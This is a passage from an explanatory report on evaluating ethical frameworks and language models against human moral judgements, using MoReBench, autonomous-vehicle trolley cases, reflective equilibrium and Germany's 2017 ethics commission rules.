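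MoReBench's main rubrics are designed not to favour any particular conclusion. To test this, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant. This neutrality is useful when several conclusions are defensible, but it means that a high score is no evidence that a model's verdict agrees with people's.

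A separate set of 150 examples covers five theories, 30 for each. The 14 models tested included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. They averaged 65.9% on Kantian ethics, 64.8% on Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, 58.0% on Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7% on David Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements among self-interested people. Scores on Scanlon's contractualism ranged from 41.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72% for Qwen3-235B.

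*MoReBench* suggests that models do better on Kant's and Bentham's theories because these are common in academic writing or because of how companies train their models. But each theory had its own dilemmas and rubrics, so the Kantian ones may just have been easier. Testing every theory on the same dilemmas, with a rubric for each theory, would make the comparison fairer.

The five theories do not include Ross's. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) tests prompts based on Ross's pluralism and Rawls's contractarianism, and reports that ethical guidance improved models' moral judgements. An overall improvement would not show that a model weighed duties as Ross described.

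In the main set of dilemmas, the models satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations logically. (The paper's text gives 77.5% and 41.5%, but the 14 models' individual scores support the higher figures.) GPT-oss-120b, a language model, graded the responses. Two human experts agreed well about which criteria a response met (Cohen's kappa of 0.75). The grader's F1 score against the experts' labels was 76.3 in the worst of five categories, so it made a fair number of mistakes.

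Longer responses have more chances to meet a criterion, and smaller models sometimes beat larger ones from the same company, perhaps because they wrote out more steps. *MoReBench* therefore also reports a length-adjusted score, which is the original score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average number of characters. A model that scores 60 with 2,000 characters drops to 30, below one that scores 45 with 1,000. Kierans and colleagues object that this adjustment rewards brief responses that satisfy the rubric without showing the reasoning. They add that mentioning a consideration is different from using it in an argument.

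### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

A model may write a good Kantian argument that has no effect on its answer. Samway and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models do not consistently base their answers on the reasoning they write out. In their data, reasons given before a choice were more closely related to how often models saved the larger group than reasons given afterwards were. They think reasons given first are a better guide to the decision, but they don't claim to have shown that those reasons caused it. The comparison was also between models, so it shows that models that cite the number of lives more often also save more lives, which could be true even if the written reasons had no effect on their choices.

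*MoReBench* compared the text models generate while deliberating with their final responses. After the correction for length, models with better deliberation tended to give better final responses (*r* = 0.47), but with so few models the result was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). Without the correction, the correlation was 0.21. For commercial models, the deliberation text was usually a generated summary, which is even weaker evidence than the full text of how the model reached its answer.

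A model may also accept a principle in general without applying it to specific cases. In 2024, Nunes and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 one questionnaire about abstract moral values and another about concrete violations. According to *Language Model Moral Competence*, the models' abstract values explained 1% to 10% of the variation in their concrete judgements, compared with 17% to 38% for people.

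A researcher can test a stated reason by changing the fact it mentions. If a model forbids swerving in Case D and gives as its reason that the plan uses the bystander's body, it should permit swerving in Case A, which lacks that feature. If it forbids both, the stated reason doesn't fully explain its answers. The researcher can test the written reasoning more directly by editing it to say that the two pedestrians would survive without the bystander, then letting the model continue. If the verdict never changes, the reasoning was probably not producing it.

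People's stated reasons should be treated with similar caution. Zhou and colleagues mention *moral dumbfounding*, in which people insist that an act is wrong but cannot explain why.

### Finding the cause of a wrong answer

When a model instructed to follow the humanity formula disagrees with respondents about Case D, there are at least three possible explanations:

- **It misapplied the theory.** The model states that the plan needs the bystander's body, but permits swerving because two lives outweigh one.
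- **It missed a relevant feature.** The model treats the bystander's death as a side effect. Swerving would then be permissible under Reading 1, so the reasoning is valid but the facts are wrong.
- **It applied the theory correctly, and people reject the verdict.** The model forbids swerving, while most respondents would swerve.

Changing the prompt can help to show whether the model missed a relevant feature of a dilemma or misapplied the theory. Suppose that Kant scholars reject the model's derivation in 40 of 100 cases. The researcher reruns those 40 with a neutral list of the relevant facts added to the prompt, and the scholars accept 25 of the new derivations. In those 25 cases the model had probably missed a feature, and in the other 15 it probably misapplied the theory. If most respondents reject the verdict in 18 of the 60 cases whose derivations the scholars accepted the first time,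 the theory itself conflicts with majority judgement in those 18.

Among the studies above, Zhou and colleagues' analysis of GPT-4's errors comes closest to separating all three. GPT-4 disagreed with the labels in 23 of the 200 deontology cases. The published percentages correspond to seven cases with a doubtful label, nine with too little context and seven with faulty reasoning. For the utilitarian cases, Zhou and colleagues attributed 78% of the disagreements to the labels. One label rated winning a card game against one's brother as more pleasant than losing to him. For such pairs, GPT-4 sometimes answered that neither outcome was more pleasant, which a utilitarian who counts both players' pleasure could accept.

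Zhou and colleagues themselves judged the disagreements, and they had an interest in their method doing well. Their category of faulty reasoning also includes responses that focused on the wrong person or a minor detail, so it doesn't separate missing a feature of the dilemma from misapplying the theory.

| Study | Misapplied theory | Missed feature | Correct but unpopular verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
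| Jin and colleagues | Partly, through the question about the rule's purpose | Yes, by counting omitted parties | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes, but mixed with missed features | Partly | Partly, as doubtful labels |
| Samway and colleagues | No | No | No |
| *MoReBench* | Partly | Yes, if the rubric lists the feature | No, because it has no survey answers |
| PhilosophyBench | No | No | No |

Two newer projects address parts of the problem. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested whether twelve models, given a moral principle, could lay out the steps from premises to verdict. One example concerns the Means Principle, which is also the issue in Case D. They then varied the output format, source text and question wording to find out whether their test measured reasoning or just format.

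*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares people's verdicts with models' verdicts, as well as the grounds each selects. In cases about justice, these grounds include desert and impartiality. The comparison can reveal that people and models agree for different reasons, although choosing a ground from a list doesn't show that the verdict depended on it.

A researcher can also ask people to apply the theory, to identify verdicts that are correct under it but unpopular. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) had annotators judge whether behaviour was acceptable from the perspective of deontology or utilitarianism. In Case D, one group could apply the humanity formula while another gave its own opinion. If the model agreed with the first group but not the second, people most likely understood the theory's verdict and rejected it.

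## Interpreting a mismatch

Something other than the theory may cause a framework's verdicts to differ from respondents' judgements. A programmer may have encoded the theory badly, the case description may omit something people care about, or respondents may have given answers that they would withdraw after a minute's thought. A researcher should rule out these explanations before concluding that the theory conflicts with moral intuition.

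### Five checks

1. Check the encoding. Derive the verdict again by hand, and find out whether another faithful version of the theory gives a different one.
2. Look for a feature left out. Ask respondents which facts decided their answers, and make sure the framework received those facts.
3. Test the judgement. Reword the case, offer more answers, present the arguments on each side and ask again.
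4. Find out how far people disagree with one another. If they divide almost evenly, no single verdict could match many more than half of them.
5. If the mismatch is still there, treat it as a conflict between theory and intuition, and state exactly which claim people reject.

The researcher should apply the first two checks to matches as well, because correcting only the mismatches overstates agreement, even if every correction is justified. Suppose a framework agrees with the majority in 70 of 100 two-option cases, and encoding mistakes have reversed its verdict in 10% of the matches and 10% of the mismatches. Correcting only the mismatches turns three of them into matches and raises agreement to 73%. Correcting all ten mistakes also turns seven matches into mismatches, so the true figure is 66%.

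### The course-keeping rule in Case A

In Case A, following the course-keeping rule means two pedestrians die, while 80 of the 100 invented respondents chose to swerve. If the researcher labelled the rule Kantian, the first check explains the mismatch. Of the Kantian encodings described earlier, only Reading 2 of the humanity formula requires staying on course, and only if the programmer models staying as refraining from action. The mismatch is evidence against the encoding, but it doesn't test Kant's ethics.

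A manufacturer might still adopt the rule for its own sake, so the other checks are worth making. Case A describes a single crash, but the rule would govern every car the company sells. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) objects to using trolley problems to decide what one driver ought to do and then turning the answer into a rule for all autonomous vehicles. If cars never left their lanes, other road users might predict their movements more easily, and people might feel safer on pavements. Respondents who saw one crash had no reason to consider either benefit. A second group could judge the same rule as a policy, with both benefits described.

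For the third check, the researcher can build on *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues, 2023), in which 406 people considered eight crashes where a car could continue into pedestrians or swerve and put its passengers at risk. Participants preferred swerving in 62.5% of answers and continuing in 18.6%, and chose "no preference" in 18.9%. About half the participants had only 15 seconds per crash. They chose swerving in 64.4% of answers, compared with 60.8% for those without a limit, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Whether participants imagined being a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer made no significant difference, although Frank and colleagues had found that perspective mattered.

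So the preference for swerving held under some changes of presentation, but these crashes resemble Case B more than Case A. Many participants may also have expected the passengers to survive, because 46% still preferred swerving and only 34% continuing when there were fewer pedestrians than passengers and the car had a green light.

The fourth check makes the conflict in Case A more precise. When asked what was permissible, 75 of the invented respondents accepted staying, which the rule requires, but 85 accepted swerving, which it forbids. Most of them therefore accept a car that stays in its lane but reject the claim that it must.

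### Leximin in Case C

Under leximin, the car should swerve in Case C because an 11% chance of survival is better than a 10% chance, but 90% of respondents in the figures used earlier chose to stay. The encoding is faithful to Leben's proposal, and the arithmetic is correct. The encoding is less clearly faithful to Rawls, because Case C doesn't meet all of his conditions for using maximin. The mismatch could therefore count against Leben's algorithm without counting against Rawls.

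Respondents would probably say that they based their answer on the number of people endangered, or on how tiny the gain was for the worst-off person. Both facts follow from the survival chances, which were part of the framework's input, but leximin gives them no weight. Taking them into account would therefore mean replacing leximin with another principle, not correcting the description of the case. Keeling's objection is a reason to make that replacement.

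People may misread small differences in percentages, so the third check should present the same risks in other ways. One group could read that in 100 such crashes, staying would kill about 90 people and swerving about 445. Another could read the case from the position of the lone pedestrian, who has a one in ten chance of surviving if the car stays. All respondents could then read the best argument for leximin, that a fair rule must be acceptable to whoever does worst under it, and the reply that the other five have almost as much reason to refuse. If 85% still choose to stay a week later, neither misread percentages nor closely divided opinion (the fourth check) explains the mismatch.

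This is a real conflict. People reject the specific claim that sparing one person a 90% risk of death justifies imposing an 89% risk on five others, but they might still accept leximin when the gain for the worst-off person is large, as many participants in the study by Bruno and colleagues seemed to.

### Reflective equilibrium

When a theory and a judgement really conflict, at least one of them is wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. To resolve this, philosophers often use *reflective equilibrium*, a method that goes back to a decision procedure Rawls proposed in 1951. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) describes it as a search for coherence between a person's moral principles and their considered judgements about cases. The wide version also includes relevant background theories. Considered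 judgements are those that people make impartially, with knowledge of the facts and a serious effort to overcome prejudice. When a judgement and a principle conflict, the person may revise either, and then checks the result against other cases.

Someone who accepts leximin but would stay in Case C can make their views consistent in at least two ways. They could keep leximin and decide that their reaction to Case C was a mistake, perhaps because a group of five attracts more sympathy than one person. Or they could trust the reaction and adopt a principle that ignores small differences in risk. But such a principle can produce the circular rankings described earlier, which gives them a reason to revise it again or to reconsider leximin.

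Critics of the method can object that two people who start with different convictions may each reach a coherent position and still disagree. Savulescu and colleagues accept that the method is unlikely to produce consensus in such a case. This is a bigger problem for a government than for a philosopher, because a government has to choose one set of rules for the cars on its roads.

### Public attitudes as one input

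The collective version of the method, meant for governments that have to make such a choice, starts with data on what the public thinks instead of one person's judgements. Savulescu and colleagues would first screen the data, removing answers that depend on mood, wording or the order of the questions. Respondents need to understand the case and have time to reflect, and they should represent the whole population. The researchers would also compare what people say with what they do. In surveys Savulescu and colleagues cite, fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so.

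Next, policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, other experts and members of the public compare the screened attitudes with the main moral theories and with existing guidelines. Citizens' juries can deliberate first and pass their conclusions to this group. An attitude gains support when several theories endorse it, and the group discards any attitude that most reasonable theories reject, however popular it is. The group doesn't try to settle which theory is true, and the policy it produces still has to go through the democratic process.

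Savulescu and colleagues apply this to preferences about crashes. The first three rows below come from the Moral Machine, and the preference about disability comes from other research.

| Public preference | Kantian view | Contractualism | Utilitarianism | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the larger number | Reject, if equality means equal chances | Accept | Accept | Strong claim to shape policy |
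| Save women before men | Reject | Reject | Reject | Disregard |
| Save the young before the old | Reject | Accept, perhaps only for large differences | Accept | Deliberate further |
| Save non-disabled people first | Reject | Perhaps for very severe disability | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Collect better evidence |

The conclusion about numbers depends on how the theories are encoded. The panel's contractualist wants the best chance of surviving without knowing who he will be. This is in effect Harsanyi's veil, which always gives the same verdict as the count rule, so the two theories that support saving more people are very close to each other. The panel's Kantian would toss a coin between one person and five, although the humanity formula under Reading 1 permits swerving in Case A. Using Scanlon's theory and Reading 1 instead might lead to different conclusions, even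 if public attitudes were the same.

Savulescu and colleagues also screen the preference for the young too lightly. They consider the Moral Machine data fairly free of framing effects, partly because visitors who relied on written descriptions answered much like those who relied on pictures. But every visitor faced a forced choice, and Bigman and Gray's participants answered very differently when they had other options. By Savulescu and colleagues' own standard, the preference needs more testing before anyone compares it with moral theories.

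They admit that they have no set procedure for mixed cases, where some theories support a common intuition and others reject it. Many of the disputes in this report, including the one over Case D, are mixed cases. The method is most useful for ruling options out. Tolmeijer and colleagues similarly recommend that debates focus on what people consider unacceptable, because agreement on the right action is unattainable.

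### Whether preferences can justify a rule

The philosopher John Harris rejects consulting the public about whom a car should kill. In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), he attributes a four-step argument to the Moral Machine's researchers and argues that every step fails. On his account, they first find out what the public prefers, then use this to claim popular acceptance and reassure buyers. Next, they presume that citizens' agreement morally licenses the preferences. Finally, they conclude that manufacturers may program cars to kill people outside the vehicle to save those inside. Savulescu and colleagues report that Harris calls the work "useless" and thinks it outrageous to treat such decisions as matters of preference.

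The third step is the weakest, because agreement among people who will mostly never meet the victim doesn't make it permissible to kill him. The Moral Machine's researchers may not have relied on it. They called three of the preferences "building blocks" for discussion and said policymakers might not endorse them, although some of the researchers proposed in a separate paper to automate decisions by aggregating votes. Savulescu and colleagues also give good reasons not to ignore the public and rely on theory. No moral theory is generally accepted, and moral theories rest partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers, who are also vulnerable to framing effects. Excluding everyone else's intuitions would require a reason to think they are uniquely unreliable.

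Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) argue in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that no valid argument leads from purely descriptive premises to a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. "Few people are honest" does not imply that dishonesty is ethical, and likewise "80% would swerve" does not imply that the car should. One could add the premise that machines ought to reflect people's observed preferences, but they reject it because people often cheat and whole societies have condoned slavery. They also point out that leaving race out of the Moral Machine was itself an ethical choice. The resulting data describe neither the public's actual values, which include its prejudices, nor values that anyone has justified.

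They give observed facts a different role. Let *C* stand for an agent's reasons and *A* for the act. One of their principles permits agent *a* to act only if

◇ₐ P(∀*x*(*C*(*x*) ⇒ₓ *A*(*x*)) ∧ *C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*)).

In words, *a* must be able to rationally believe (◇ₐ) that it is possible (P) for everyone with these reasons to act on them while *a*'s own reasons still apply and *a* acts. Suppose an ambulance driver uses the siren on every trip, urgent or not, to arrive sooner. If all ambulance drivers did this, other drivers might start ignoring sirens, and using one would no longer save time. The duty comes from the principle, but applying it requires knowing whether drivers would ignore sirens, which a survey of them can show.

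In another example, a pedestrian runs in front of a car that has a second car close behind it. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker conclude that the driver must brake, because braking might not cause a crash, whereas failing to brake is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. They see little point in polling people, since the answer depends on the physical facts. Their principle is less helpful in Case A, where both options are certain to kill somebody. It forbids acts that the agent must believe will thwart another person's ethical plans without that person's consent, so when applied by hand it seems to rule out both options.

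The best reply to their logical objection is to accept it and add a narrower premise, that a government ought to give some weight to its citizens' considered attitudes when reasonable theories disagree. This premise doesn't imply that anyone should imitate cheats or slaveholders, and it can be defended on democratic grounds. Together with survey data, it can support a conclusion about policy. Someone still has to argue for the premise, so a researcher who reports 80% agreement and then calls the car ethical has left out the most important part of the argument.

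Kim, Donaldson and Hooker extend their criticism to GenEth, the program that learns from ethicists' answers. They argue that we can know ethicists' intuitions usually fit valid principles only if we already know the principles, in which case we could program those directly. A follower of Ross can answer that every theory has to start from some judgement. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker's own principles rest on the claim that if a reason justifies an act for one agent, it justifies that act for every agent to whom it applies. Many people find this plausible, but accepting it also requires a judgement that can't be derived from a survey or formula.

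### Whether dilemmas can test a machine

LaCroix objects to using these dilemmas because philosophers design them to have no right answer. Anti-realists, who deny that there are objective moral facts, could reply that what people find acceptable is the closest thing to a measure of ethical behaviour. LaCroix grants this but thinks it misses the point, because researchers often believe they are measuring ethics when they are measuring opinion. He worries that companies could then call a vehicle "ethical" because it does well on an accepted set of trolley problems.

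LaCroix's argument is convincing against a single score from a set of dilemmas, but less so against comparisons between cases. He says the proper way to use a thought experiment is to change a situation until people's intuitions change, then analyse which feature was responsible. Comparing Case A with Case D does this. If people's judgements change between the two cases but a framework's verdict doesn't, the framework ignores something people respond to. Researchers can conclude this without assuming that either the people or the framework is right.

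A case can also belong to a set of dilemmas without being hard. If nine in ten people would stay in Case C even after hearing the argument for swerving, it is not a dilemma for most of them. Under reflective equilibrium, considered judgements like theirs are part of the evidence for or against a theory. LaCroix could still call their agreement a fact about people and not about ethics, but that distinction is less sharp than he suggests.

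### Equal rights and the German rules

Human-rights law gives a reason to disregard some preferences, however stable. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects everyone's right to life, and Article 14 forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of Convention rights. Critics argue that if cars in one country always hit the old person and cars in another always hit the child, each country would deny one group the equal protection of the law. They also doubt that a survey would help a manufacturer in court. In *Healthcare at Home Limited v The Common Services Agency*, the UK Supreme Court held that judges apply the standard of the reasonable person themselves, and that witnesses cannot establish it by saying what they would have done.

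This objection is strong against rules that single out a category of people, but it doesn't settle Case A, where all three pedestrians have the same right to life and the options differ only in how many people die and who was already in danger. Doctors sometimes consider age when allocating organs, but this offers limited support for age preferences here because denying someone an organ is different from steering a car into him.

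*Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report of Germany's commission on the subject, takes a similar view of personal features. Its Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in an unavoidable accident. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another. Under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but those who create the risk must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

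Savulescu and colleagues read the last part as forbidding a car to swerve and sacrifice an uninvolved person. On that reading, the car should stay on course in Cases A, C, D and E, but may swerve in Case B because the passenger helps create the risk. If the programmer chooses to swerve in B, the rule matches the majority in every case except A, based on the shares used earlier to calculate agreement. But another programmer could use the sentence about reducing injuries to justify swerving in A as well. The commission's defenders would have to say which encoding they accept before anyone treats Case A as a conflict between the commission and the public.

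The conflict over age looks clearer, since the rule forbids what many Moral Machine visitors chose. The encoding is not in doubt and the rule deliberately omits age, so the mismatch passes the first two checks. It fails the third, because most of Bigman and Gray's participants rejected the use of age when they were given that option. Much of the apparent opposition to the German rule may therefore come from the forced choice. Even if a better survey found a stable preference for the young, the commission could still defend its rule by appealing to equal rights, and its critics would have to answer that argument rather than cite the percentage.

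The German government adopted an action plan to implement the commission's rules on 23 August 2017, according to *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* by the law firm Bird & Bird. Germany later led the drafting of a comprehensive law on self-driving cars. At the European level, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), an independent expert report by Bonnefon, Černý and colleagues, made recommendations on road safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility.

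The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) then set procedures and technical specifications for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It remains in force, though the European Commission (2026) amended several of its definitions. This regulation and national driving law are the sources to check for what a manufacturer may program today, because the 2017 rules were a commission's ethical guidelines.

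### What high agreement can support

High agreement on easy cases can help to show that an encoding works. Every theory discussed here forbids running over a child to avoid a puddle, so an encoding that permits it almost certainly contains a mistake. Such cases are little use for comparing the theories, because the theories agree on them.

If a framework also matches people's judgements on held-out cases, they may find a self-driving car that follows it easier to predict. Researchers would need to test this separately, because what people would choose can differ from what they expect a car to do. They could describe a crash, ask respondents to predict the car's action, and compare the predictions with the framework's verdicts.

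Agreement is some evidence that the public would accept a car's behaviour, but acceptance also depends on other things. Tolmeijer and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to use various autonomous cars, and the answers were converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The average was about 0.56 after neutral technical descriptions, 0.43 after information about crashes, and 0.69 after information about benefits and comparisons with human drivers. Everyone saw the descriptions in the same order, so order may explain part of the change. Even so, a manufacturer could lose the public's trust after a few widely reported crashes, even if its cars' verdicts stayed the same.

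High agreement cannot show that a verdict is right. The Condorcet jury theorem shows why. Suppose 101 people judge a case independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, perhaps because the case appeals to a common prejudice, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Both groups would typically split about 60 to 40, so their agreement rates would look the same. Asking a million people would make the majority almost certain to be right in the first case and almost certain to be wrong in the second.

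Savulescu and colleagues think an intuition gains support when people in many cultures share it, provided nobody has shown it to be biased. This condition matters because the theorem assumes independent judgements, and people who share a prejudice or misread the same picture are not judging independently. A researcher who treats agreement as evidence that a verdict is right needs some reason to trust the judgements besides their number, such as evidence that respondents understood the risks and kept their answer after hearing the case against it.
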